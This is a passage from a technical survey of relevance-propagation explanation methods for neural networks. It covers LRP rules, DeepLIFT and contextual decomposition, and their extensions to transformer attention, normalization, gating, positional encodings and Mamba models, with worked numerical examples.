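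Samek, Arras and colleagues use these points to argue for some rules over others. The 0-rule compares the actual activations with the origin, which is usually far from any real data. They argue that this is likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. The points for the epsilon and gamma rules are closer to the actual activations. None of the three points involves negative activations, so these rules suit layers that receive their inputs from a ReLU.

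The argument has two weak points. The factor c_k is exactly constant only for the output neuron, and in lower layers treating it as constant is an approximation that depends on it changing slowly. The theory also does not specify which reference point to use. Montavon and colleagues require relevance to be conserved and never negative, but they note that an explanation can meet both requirements by spreading the score evenly over all pixels or by assigning all of it to the first pixel. Deep Taylor decomposition thus replaces the choice of a rule with the choice of a reference point, which is easier to reason about.

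The same framework produces special rules for the first layer, where inputs are not ReLU activations. Under the 0-rule, a pixel with a value of zero never receives relevance, even if the network relied on the pixel being dark. The zB-rule instead uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values, l and h. It replaces the term xw with (x − l)w for a positive weight and (x − h)w for a negative one. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a black pixel with a weight of −3 has a term of (0 − 1) × (−3) = 3, because a white pixel in its place would have lowered the neuron's sum by 3.

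The w²-rule is for inputs without fixed limits. It ignores their values and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, so x₁ and x₂ would each receive half of the relevance of h₁. This corresponds to the nearest root point, (1.5, 1.5), which requires raising x₂ as well as lowering x₁. The flat rule divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs. It shows which region feeds into the neuron but not which features in that region contributed. Samek, Arras and colleagues list it among the rules that do not follow from deep Taylor decomposition.

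### ReLU layers and gradient times input

A ReLU has only one input, so conservation requires the relevance of its output to pass unchanged to that input. LRP treats other functions of a single number, such as tanh, the same way.

This explains why the 0-rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, the result of Ancona and colleagues. Let g_k be the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation a_k, and suppose that R_k = a_k g_k. At the output this is true, because the gradient of the logit with respect to itself is 1. If neuron k is active, a_k equals z_k, so its message to input j is

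(a_j w_jk / z_k) a_k g_k = a_j w_jk g_k

If the neuron is inactive, it has no relevance and no gradient passes through it. Summing the messages to j gives a_j times the gradient with respect to a_j. The same step applies to each lower layer, down to the input. The argument also holds with biases, as long as z_k includes them.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT, states the result for all piecewise linear activation functions. However, the derivation works only if the function's output equals its slope times its input. This is true of a ReLU but not of min(1, z), which has an output of 1 and a slope of zero at z = 2. Nor is it true of tanh. At z = 2, the 0-rule passes on the full output of 0.96, whereas the slope times z is 0.14.

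Rules that resemble the 0-rule also produce scores close to gradient times input. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations. They used the epsilon rule throughout, or replaced it in the penultimate layer with the gamma or positive-only rule. Scores from the epsilon and gamma versions correlated at 0.95 with gradient times input, but those from the positive-only version correlated at only 0.68. Higgs and colleagues therefore want users to justify their choice of rule. They say ignoring negative terms can suit classification, where the user wants evidence for a class, but can mislead in weather forecasting, where the outcome depends on a balance of opposing processes.

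The connection to gradients also means that the 0-rule can miss inputs that matter. For example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) equals 1 at a = b = 1, because the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0. If both inputs were 0, y would be 0. But the 0-rule assigns all the relevance to the output bias of 1 and none to the inputs, because the ReLU contributes nothing to the output. The gamma and positive-only rules give the same result because they also multiply by the ReLU's activation of 0. Leave-one-out misses the inputs as well, since either input alone is enough to keep the ReLU at 0.

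### DeepLIFT: differences from a reference

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduces DeepLIFT, which explains why an activation differs from its value on a reference input. For a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its change from the reference, and the bias cancels because it is the same in both runs. For a ReLU or another function of one number, the Rescale rule multiplies the contributions by the ratio of the change in the output to the change in the input.

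In the example, the reference is a = b = 0. The sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 on the reference input to −1 on the actual input, with a and b each contributing −1 to the change of −2. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ratio of output change to input change is therefore 0.5, so each input contributes −0.5 to the ReLU's output. Because y subtracts the ReLU's output, each input contributes 0.5 to y. These contributions sum to 1, the difference between y and its reference value of 0.

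DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also behaves better near a threshold. For example, ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0.1 at x = 10.1. The 0-rule gives x a share of 10.1 and the bias a share of −10, while the Rescale rule, with a reference of zero, gives x a share of 0.1.

The Rescale rule can give misleading contributions when inputs cancel each other. For example, a network can compute min(a, b) as a − ReLU(a − b). At a = 3 and b = 2, with a zero reference, the ReLU receives and outputs 1, so the Rescale rule assigns contributions of 3 to a and −2 to b for the ReLU's output. Subtracting these from the direct contribution of 3 from a leaves 0 for a and 2 for b. But the minimum depends on both inputs, since it would be zero if either were zero.

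Shrikumar and colleagues therefore introduced a second rule, RevealCancel. It treats all the positive changes as one player and all the negative changes as another, and calculates each player's Shapley value. In the example, the positive change of 3 raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so it receives the average, 2. The negative change has no effect if it comes first and lowers the output by 2 if it comes second, so it receives −1. After the subtraction, a and b each contribute 1 to the minimum. For the neuron max(0, 3a − 2b) at a = 2 and b = 1, RevealCancel assigns 5 to a and −1 to b. These are exactly the Shapley values of the features, because each player is a single feature.

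Neither of DeepLIFT's two rules, Rescale and RevealCancel, is better for every layer. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 5), and its input x is the sum of 6 and −3. Since x is only 3, the neuron outputs zero. Rescale assigns zero to both parts of the input, while RevealCancel assigns 0.5 to the 6 and −0.5 to the −3, because the 6 alone would have activated the neuron. Rescale's result is better if inputs below the threshold are only noise.

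Shrikumar and colleagues saw this difference in two experiments. In the first, they ranked the pixels of 1,000 handwritten digits by how much more each pixel supported the actual digit than another digit, then erased the highest-ranked pixels, up to 20% of the image. Erasing the pixels chosen by RevealCancel shifted the network's output towards the other digit more than erasing those chosen by the gradient methods. The shift was smaller when some layers used the Rescale rule instead. The second experiment used a network that recognises short patterns in simulated DNA sequences. DeepLIFT worked best there with the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. A convolutional layer also computes weighted sums, but each neuron takes input from only a small patch, and all patches share the same weights. Neither experiment included a perturbation method.

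Shrikumar and colleagues used a black image as the reference input for digits. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled versions of the sequence. *Not Just a Black Box* notes that DeepLIFT and LRP give similar scores if every neuron is zero on the reference input, as happens in a ReLU network with no biases and a reference input of zero.

### Contextual decomposition: splitting the forward pass

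Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced contextual decomposition in *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) to score phrases as well as single words in an LSTM. Singh, Murdoch and Yu extended it to convolutional networks in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018). The user chooses a group of features, and the method splits every activation in the forward pass into u, the part that comes from the group, and v, which contains everything else, including interactions between the group and the other features. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) mainly studies these interactions.

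A fully connected layer multiplies u and v by its weights separately. Singh and colleagues divide its bias between the two parts in proportion to their absolute sizes. For a ReLU, they use

u′ = ReLU(u), v′ = ReLU(u + v) − ReLU(u)

For h₁, the group {x₁} gives u = 2 and v = −1, and the ReLU leaves both unchanged. The group {x₂} gives u = −1 and v = 2, which become 0 and 1. The method conserves the score within each run, since u and v add up to the output of 1. It does not conserve it across runs, since the separate scores of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 0, which add up to 2. In both runs, the cancellation between x₁ and x₂ goes into v, so neither feature's own score includes it.

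An earlier version of the rule avoided this discrepancy by averaging over the two orders in which u and v can enter, as a Shapley value does. Averaging gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5. Singh and colleagues abandoned this version because, on deep image networks, it produced extremely large scores in areas that they thought should not influence the decision. Switching rules made little difference on their smaller networks for digits and film reviews. They judged the new rule by looking at heatmaps, so their evidence supports the plausibility of its explanations more than their faithfulness.

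The new ReLU rule also brings contextual decomposition close to perturbation. In a network with only fully connected and ReLU layers and no biases, u is always the activation the network would have if every feature outside the group were zero, so the group's score is the network's output on that input. Biases and max-pooling make the two methods differ. Singh and colleagues observed this on an image network, where the two methods gave similar activations in early layers and diverged later.

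Scoring groups directly can reveal interactions that adding up word scores cannot. In one film review that the network wrongly classified as positive, contextual decomposition scored one phrase as positive and another as negative, and the error appeared only when the two were joined. However, each group needs its own run, which takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so scoring every word takes about as much compute as leave-one-out.

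### Max-pooling layers

For a max-pooling layer, the winner-take-all rule gives all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation. Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend this rule for LRP. Contextual decomposition does the equivalent in the forward pass by keeping the u and v of that neuron. Alternatively, a proportional rule divides the relevance according to the activations, as if the layer had summed them.

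The example network shows how much this choice matters. With the 0-rule in the fully connected layers, the relevance of logit A moves down as follows:

| Layer | Winner-take-all | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| p₁, p₂ | 6, −2 | 6, −2 |
| h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | 0, 6, 0, −2 | 1.5, 4.5, 0, −2 |
| x₁, x₂ | 4, 0 | 6, −2 |

Under winner-take-all, h₂ receives 6 and passes 4 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. The −2 from h₄ goes to x₂ and cancels the 2 from h₂. Under the proportional rule, h₁ receives 1.5 of the 6, because its activation is 1 and h₂'s is 3. It passes 3 to x₁ and −1.5 to x₂. Both rules conserve the score in every layer, but they give different results on whether x₂ counted against A.

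Leave-one-out agrees with winner-take-all. Setting x₁ to zero lowers A from 4 to 0, and setting x₂ to zero leaves it at 4, so the scores are 4 and 0. Gradient times input gives the same scores, because near this input A equals 2(x₁ + x₂) − 2x₂ = 2x₁. The proportional rule differs because it gives relevance to h₁, which is smaller than h₂. As long as both inputs are non-negative, x₁ − x₂ never exceeds x₁ + x₂, so h₁ cannot affect the output. The proportional rule is hard to justify here, even as a description of the internal steps, because the maximum discards h₁.

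Winner-take-all is harder to defend when the largest activations are nearly equal. If two neurons have activations of 3.00 and 2.99, the first receives all the relevance, even though removing it would lower the maximum by only 0.01. A tiny change in the input can then move that relevance to the other neuron and to a different part of the image. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to treat maxima, and avoided the question in their digit network by leaving out pooling layers. Average pooling doesn't have this problem because an average is a weighted sum, so the usual rules apply.

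The rule for the fully connected layers also affects the result. With winner-take-all pooling and the same rule in every fully connected layer, logit A divides as follows:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.40 | 0.13 | 2.53 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 4 |
| Positive-only | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |

The positive-only rule makes x₂ look like evidence for A because it drops the −2 from p₂ at the top of the network, which would otherwise offset x₂'s positive contribution through h₂. If we use the 0-rule for the top layer and the positive-only rule for the layer below, the scores return to 4 and 0.

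### The output softmax

Starting from a logit makes the output softmax unnecessary to decompose, but it has a drawback. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a feature that supports all classes equally can receive a high score for A without making A more likely than its rivals. (In transformers, a softmax also occurs inside the attention layers, where starting from the logits does not avoid it.)

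One alternative is to explain the difference between two logits. In the example, logit B gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 2. Under the 0-rule with winner-take-all pooling, we can subtract these from the scores for A:

| Target | Value | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Logit B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A − B | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The score of x₂ is zero for A but −2 for A − B, because x₂ supports the rival class. Both scores are valid, since the first concerns why the logit of A is 4 and the second why A is favoured over B. With many classes, the user has to pick a rival or compare with all of them. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest comparing with all classes by subtracting a feature's average contribution across them from its contribution to the class in question. With two classes, this halves the scores for A − B, so x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives −1.

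Subtracting the input scores for class B from those for class A can give a different result from decomposing A − B directly. With the positive-only rule, subtraction gives a score of 2.67 for x₁ and −0.67 for x₂. If we add a neuron that computes A − B and start the decomposition there, the same rule gives 1.33 for x₁ and 0.67 for x₂, so the score for x₂ changes sign.

The third possible target is the probability. Users often want this explained, but it flattens out as it nears 0 or 1. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid, which maps a logit to a value between 0 and 1, applied to x₁ + x₂. With a zero reference, the output starts at 0.5. At x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, it is almost 1, and x₁ receives a contribution of 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 100, the output is still almost 1, so each input receives 0.25. The contribution of x₁ to the probability has halved even though its contribution to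 the logit has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer to explain the logit.

Perturbation methods must also target either the logit or the probability. In the example network, removing x₂ leaves logit A unchanged but raises the probability of A from 0.88 to 0.98. Comparisons should therefore use the same target for every method. In their study of a network that answers questions about images, Samek, Arras and colleagues measured occlusion by the change in probability but computed LRP and gradient times input from the logit, so some of the differences they found may come from the target rather than the method.

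### Combining rules in one network

The first applications of LRP used one rule for the whole network. Later work assigned different rules to different layers, and Samek, Arras and colleagues explain the usual pattern. The computation remaining near the output is fairly simple, so the 0-rule or the epsilon rule can follow it closely. In the stacked convolutional layers below, the effect of any single pixel is hard to identify, and rules that favour positive terms give more stable results. The input layer uses a rule suited to pixel values.

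Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that people had adopted this pattern because the heatmaps looked better, and set out to measure its effect. Their composite rule sets use the epsilon rule (or the 0-rule) for the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers, with the flat rule as an option for the input layer. They tested these rule sets on two image classifiers, CaffeNet and the deeper VGG-16. For CaffeNet, they used about 10,000 images from the Pascal VOC 2007 dataset, many of which show objects of several classes. For VGG-16, they used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

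Both datasets include boxes that people drew around the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues calculated the fraction of positive relevance that fell inside the target object's box. They also calculated a weighted score, which multiplies this fraction by the ratio of image area to box area so that small objects count for more. Spreading relevance evenly over the image gives a weighted score of 1. For comparison, they included guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass.

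| Method | CaffeNet, fraction inside | CaffeNet, weighted | VGG-16, fraction inside | VGG-16, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat input rule | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.539 | 2.664 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.470 | 1.943 | 0.710 | 1.640 |
| 0-rule everywhere | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
| Positive-only rule everywhere | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |
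| Even spread | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 |

Both composites clearly outperform the other methods on CaffeNet. The positive-only rule does worst there, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to its tendency to highlight every object in the image, whatever the target class. The 0-rule does reasonably well on CaffeNet but comes last on VGG-16. They attribute this to VGG-16's greater depth, since gradients in deep networks vary erratically from one input to the next, an effect known as gradient shattering.

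The composite's advantage is less clear on VGG-16. With α = 1, it beats the positive-only rule on the weighted score but puts a slightly smaller fraction of relevance inside the box. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that combining rules matters more than tuning their parameters, which is true of CaffeNet. On VGG-16, however, switching from the positive-only rule to the α = 1 composite adds about 0.10 to the weighted score, while then switching to α = 2 with the flat input rule adds about another 0.20. The flat rule can't explain this second gain, because adding it to the α = 1 composite changes almost nothing.

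These numbers measure how well the explanations locate objects, which is only an indirect sign of faithfulness. Kohlbrenner and colleagues assume that the networks base their decisions mainly on the object. To check this, they covered either the object or the background with the average colour and found that covering the object lowered the logit more. But this shows only that the assumption holds on average. Samek, Arras and colleagues mention a competition-winning classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. A faithful explanation of that classifier would highlight the tag and get a poor localization score.

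The best rule set in the experiment also has little support from deep Taylor decomposition, since neither the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 nor the flat rule follows from it, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues. The ranking does not hold for every network. They used the positive-only rule for the image part of the question-answering network because it had worked better than a composite of rules in earlier experiments. The epsilon rule worked well for a text classifier built from convolutional layers.

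For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest starting with the positive-only rule in every hidden layer. If the task has an objective measure of explanation quality, they recommend trying different combinations of rules and keeping the one that scores best. The resulting explanation can be no more trustworthy than the measure. If the measure is a deletion test, the user is choosing the decomposition that best predicts the effects of perturbations.

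## What further rules do transformers need?

Transformers are the networks behind most current language models and many image classifiers. The classical rules cover their fully connected layers, but transformers also multiply and divide activations by other activations. The classical rules assume a weighted sum whose weights are the same for every input, whereas a transformer computes many of its multipliers from the input. A propagation rule must either treat such a multiplier as a constant, so that it receives no relevance, or specify how much relevance it receives.

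A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates these vectors in a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Both layers add their result to the vector they started from. The 0-rule can handle this addition, since it is a sum. The difficulties come from four other operations:

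- Normalization rescales a vector to keep its entries in a steady range.
- Gated units multiply one activation by another.
- Attention weights determine how much each token takes from the others.
- Positional encodings supply the order of the tokens, which attention would otherwise ignore.

### Normalization

A common form of normalization, RMSNorm, divides every entry of a vector by the root mean square of all its entries. For x = (3, 4), the mean of the squares is 12.5 and its square root is 3.54, so the first output is 3/3.54 = 0.849.

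Gradient times input, which equals the 0-rule in ReLU networks, gives scores here that sum to zero instead of to the output, 0.849. Raising x₁ increases both the numerator and the denominator, so x₁ scores only 0.543. Raising x₂ increases only the denominator, so x₂ scores −0.543.

The same happens for any other vector. Doubling every entry leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged, because the denominator doubles too. The gradient-times-input scores sum to the rate at which the output changes when all entries grow in proportion, so they sum to zero.

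Real networks add a small constant ε under the root, so a tiny part of the relevance survives. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculate this part for LayerNorm, a variant that subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. The surviving fraction is ε/(ε + variance). With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 10⁻⁶, one layer keeps only about a millionth of the relevance.

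Ali and colleagues solve the problem by holding the denominator fixed. RMSNorm then divides by a constant, so x₁ receives all of the 0.849 and x₂ receives 0. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which needs no special treatment because it is already linear. For example, the entries 2 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the second output is (6 − 4)/2 = 1. With the standard deviation fixed, the entry 6 receives 1.5 and the entry 2 receives −0.5.

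These scores have the right sum, but they leave out the effect of each entry on the denominator. If we set x₂ to zero in the RMSNorm example, the first output rises from 0.849 to 1.414. The leave-one-out score of x₂ is therefore −0.566, whereas treating the denominator as fixed gives it a score of 0.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same treatment of the denominator from deep Taylor decomposition, using zero as the reference point. At zero, each output responds only to its own input, so that input receives all the relevance. But the expansion approximates the layer poorly. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the slope at zero is 1,000, so the expansion gives an output of 3,000 instead of 0.849. *AttnLRP* puts the difference into a constant term, then drops this term or assigns it to the same input. The stronger reason for the rule is that it conserves relevance where gradient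 times input loses nearly all of it.

### Products and gated units

Gradient times input also gives products too much relevance in total. For f = ab with a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6, but each factor scores 6, so the total is 12. The half-rule gives each factor half of the relevance, here 3. Achtibat and colleagues show that these are also the Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so both factors receive equal shares. By the same argument, each of N factors receives 1/N of the relevance, but if the network multiplies them in several steps, the shares can depend on how the factors are grouped.

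Products occur in the feed-forward layers of models such as Llama 2, where two fully connected layers take the same vector as input. The output of one, the gate, goes through the SiLU activation function, and the network multiplies the result by the output of the other. SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, a smooth function similar to the ReLU.

Suppose the gate receives z = 2 and the other branch has the value 1. SiLU(2) is 1.76, so the product is also 1.76. Three rules divide it as follows:

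| Rule | Gate | Other branch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.18 | 1.76 | 3.94 |
| Identity rule for SiLU, then half-rule | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| Constant gate | 0 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

Gradient times input counts the product twice here and also overstates the gate, because the slope of SiLU at 2 is 1.09 while the ratio of its output to its input is only 0.88. The identity rule corrects the second error by passing relevance through SiLU unchanged, as LRP does for any function of a single number, which is equivalent to holding the sigmoid factor fixed. The same rule covers GELU, another smooth relative of the ReLU. The rule took some time to become standard. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward activations.

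Both the half-rule and the constant gate conserve relevance, so conservation is not a basis for choosing between them. Treating the gate as a constant makes sense if it merely switches the other branch on or off. But the network computes the gate from the same token as the other branch, and if what the gate detects is the reason for the output, treating it as a constant hides that reason. The half-rule avoids this by always assigning half the relevance to the gate, but it does so even when the gate hardly varies from one input to the next.

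The same choice arises in mixture-of-experts models, which contain several feed-forward networks called experts. A routing layer selects a few experts for each token, computes weights for them with a softmax and adds up their weighted outputs. A rule can treat the routing weights as constants or pass relevance through them.

### CP-LRP: attention weights as constants

An attention layer uses fully connected layers to compute a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by each token's key entry by entry, adds up the products and rescales the sum by a constant. This gives one score per token. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the output is the average of the values under these weights.

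For example, suppose a token with a query of 1.1 attends only to two other tokens, which have keys of 1 and 0 and values of 4 and 8. The scores are 1.1 and 0, so the weights are about 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

Gradient times input gives the two tokens 3 and 2 through the values, and these sum to the correct 5. But the gradient also passes through the attention weights. Raising the score of token 1 moves weight from the value 8 to the value 4, which lowers the output. This adds −0.8 for the key of token 1 and −0.8 for the query, so the total falls to 3.4. Ali and colleagues show that the discrepancy is twice the covariance between the scores and the token vectors that the layer averages. The factor is two because each score is a product of a query and a key.

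Their method, which later papers call CP-LRP (conservative propagation), holds the attention weights fixed. The output is then an ordinary weighted sum, and the 0-rule assigns token 1 a relevance of 3, token 2 a relevance of 2, and the query none. CP-LRP also treats normalization denominators as constants.

Neither change requires new code for the backward pass. Deep-learning software has a command, usually named "detach", that keeps a number's value but blocks gradients from passing through it. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights and the denominators, then compute gradient times input on the modified network. This takes no longer than computing it on the original network.

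They checked conservation on a film-review classifier and a digit classifier by comparing the sum of each explanation with the model's output. The CP-LRP sums followed the output closely, with small differences that they attribute to biases. The gradient times input sums on the digit classifier were almost anticorrelated with the output.

Because CP-LRP fixes the attention weights, it describes how the values produced the output given where the network attended, but not why it attended there. In the example, token 1 receives 3. If we delete token 1, all the weight moves to token 2 and the output rises to 8, which gives token 1 a leave-one-out score of −3. If we instead replace its key and value with zeros, the weights become equal and the output falls to 4, for a score of 1. CP-LRP omits the shift in attention that causes the difference between these results.

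### AttnLRP: relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, also explains the attention weights. It first divides the output among its terms, 3 and 2, then uses the half-rule to split each term between the weight and the value. The weights receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the values. Next, it passes the relevance of the weights back to the scores:

R_i = z_i (R′_i − s_i ΣR′)

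Here z_i is the score of token i, s_i is its attention weight, R′_i is the relevance assigned to that weight, and ΣR′ is the total relevance over all the weights. The rule follows from a Taylor expansion of the softmax at the actual scores.

For token 1, this gives 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.4. The negative sign is appropriate, since attending more to token 1 would lower the output. Token 2 has a score of zero, so its score receives nothing. Finally, the half-rule splits the −0.4 between the query and the key of token 1. Adding up the shares for each token gives:

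| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 3.4 |
| CP-LRP | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.3 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| Leave-one-out, replacing with zeros | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Like leave-one-out, AttnLRP shows that the query lowers the output, which CP-LRP cannot show. But both LRP methods rank token 1 above token 2, while leave-one-out ranks token 2 higher.

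The AttnLRP scores sum to 2.1 instead of 5 because the softmax rule does not pass on all the relevance it receives. Suppose the softmax has two inputs, both 0, so the weights are 0.5 each, and the incoming relevance is (1, 0). The rule returns (0, 0). If both inputs are 5, the weights are the same, but the rule returns (2.5, −2.5). Both results sum to 0, although the incoming relevance sums to 1.

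The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but the rule also depends on their actual values. In a layer without positional encodings, adding the same vector to every key shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount. This doesn't change any output, but it can change the relevance of the scores from (0, 0) to (2.5, −2.5).

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment "technically violates the conservation property". They assign the missing relevance to a bias, which in both examples receives the entire relevance of 1. Bach and colleagues had already treated biases as extra neurons with relevance, and if the bias is counted this way, the total relevance is conserved. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the softmax needs such a term because it gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when all the scores are zero.

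*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the AttnLRP rules as conserving relevance locally. The rules for products do, but the softmax rule does so only if the bias counts as a recipient of relevance, and the input scores then no longer sum to the logit.

Other rules force the softmax to conserve relevance, but they can be unstable. One is the identity rule, which passes the relevance of each weight straight to its score. Suppose a score of 0.001 is the sum of two query-key products, 2 and −1.999. If the identity rule gives this score a relevance of 1, the next step divides by 0.001 and assigns 2,000 and −1,999 to the two products. Spreading the bias evenly over the scores leads to the same problem. When Achtibat and colleagues tried these two rules on a Llama 2 example, relevance reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵, while the scores from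 AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. A third rule leaves out the bias and rescales the remaining contributions to the correct total. This can flip signs, and it fails when two scores are both 5, because the contributions then sum to zero and can't be rescaled.

You et al. argue that the softmax rule itself introduces error, because a linear expansion cannot capture the large change that removing an input may cause. In the example with two scores of 5, setting the first score to zero lowers the first weight from 0.5 to 0.007. The slope at the original scores is 0.25, so the expansion predicts a fall of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, more than twice the entire weight. They also object that equal scores produce equal weights by default, without any evidence from the input, and that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the tokens. This objection does not favour CP-LRP, which uses the same equal weights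 to divide relevance among the values.

The expansion fails in a different way when one token receives nearly all the attention. That token's weight is then close to 1 and the slope of the softmax is close to zero, so the scores get almost no relevance, although the values still get their half.

AttnLRP also needs different rules for different kinds of transformer. Achtibat and colleagues use the epsilon rule for all linear layers in language models, but this rule produces noisy explanations in vision transformers, which process image patches as tokens. For vision transformers, they use the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 for convolutional layers and γ = 0.05 for most other linear layers, but keep the epsilon rule for the linear layers inside attention. They chose this combination based on its performance in perturbation tests, and they warn that other models may need other values of γ.

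### Positional encodings

Without positional information, attention would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same set of tokens. Some transformers therefore add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Others use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens. For example, if a query and a key are both (1, 0), their score is 1 when they are at the same position and 0.5 when their rotations differ by 60 degrees.

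Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier methods ignored position. The paper redefines the input as pairs of tokens and positions, so that position receives its own relevance. Each layer that uses rotary encodings gets a separate positional input.

They use the epsilon rule for a sum to divide relevance between the token vector and the position vector added to it. If an entry is 0.6 in the token vector and 0.2 in the position vector, and their sum has a relevance of 1.6, the token receives 1.2 and the position 0.4. One of their lemmas states that ignoring the relevance of the position vectors violates conservation, and in this example it would lose 0.4. But this depends on how one defines the input. Ali and colleagues use the vector that already includes the position, so their scores keep the full 1.6 but don't show how much of it is due to position.

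For rotary encodings, Bakish and colleagues start from the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the rotated queries and keys. They treat the rotation as one factor of a product and assign it half of that relevance. If a score has a relevance of 1, the rotated query and the rotated key receive 0.5 each, and 0.25 of each goes to the rotation, so position receives 0.5 in total. This fraction is the same however much position changed the score, even if it had no effect because both tokens are at the same position. The rule is therefore better at showing which positions received relevance than at measuring how much position mattered.

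A second lemma states that the rules for positional encodings inside attention conserve relevance, but this does not make the whole explanation conservative. The relevance that reaches the queries and keys has already passed through AttnLRP's softmax rule, which assigns part of it to a bias. Bakish and colleagues also add up only the positive contributions at the end. If a token's contributions are 2 and −1 and its positional contributions are 0.5 and −0.5, their sum is 1, but the final score is 2.5.

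Rotary encodings affect the output only through the attention weights, so a method that holds those weights fixed, such as CP-LRP, cannot assign the encodings any relevance. Suppose an attention head always copies the first word of a sentence. CP-LRP would assign the relevance to that word but could not show that the head copied it because of its position. According to a third lemma, explanations without positional rules have low faithfulness when a task depends heavily on position.

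### RelP and MambaLRP

Researchers who study how language models work often want to score internal components as well as input tokens. The standard method, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with its activation from a second prompt, and measures how the output changes. This perturbation method needs a separate run for every component. A faster approximation multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output.

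In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace this gradient with a coefficient from LRP. LRP can write the relevance of a component as its activation times a coefficient ρ. RelP keeps ρ but multiplies it by the difference between the activations on the two prompts:

score = (activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) × ρ

The scores estimate the effects of replacing activations, so they need not add up to the model's output.

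Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combine rules from several methods. They treat normalization denominators and attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. They use the identity rule for SiLU and GELU and the half-rule for gates, as AttnLRP does. Linear layers can use the 0-rule, the epsilon rule or the gamma rule.

They can implement most of these rules by rewriting the network so that its outputs stay the same but its gradients change. For the half-rule, they rewrite a product ab as 0.5ab + 0.5[ab], where the brackets mark a constant. With a = 2 and b = 3, the value is still 6, but gradient times input now gives 3 to each factor.

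Fixing the attention weights has a drawback here too. Some components may affect the output only by changing where later layers attend. When the weights are fixed, no relevance reaches these components, so RelP scores them zero even if patching them would change the output.

Mamba models need similar rules, although they use a recurrent state instead of attention. Their update has the form

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t x_t

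and the output at each step is c_t h_t. This resembles the update rule behind REAT, but the network computes b_t and c_t from the current input x_t, and a_t depends on it as well. Gradient times input therefore counts x_t more than once. In the simplest case, where b_t = x_t, an input of 3 adds 9 to the state but scores 18.

*MambaLRP* (2024) holds the three coefficients fixed, which makes the update linear in the inputs and the previous state. It uses the identity rule for SiLU activations and the half-rule for the gates that multiply the result. As with attention, holding the coefficients fixed leaves out an input's influence on how much information the model keeps or discards.

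### Forward decomposition: DecompX and DePass

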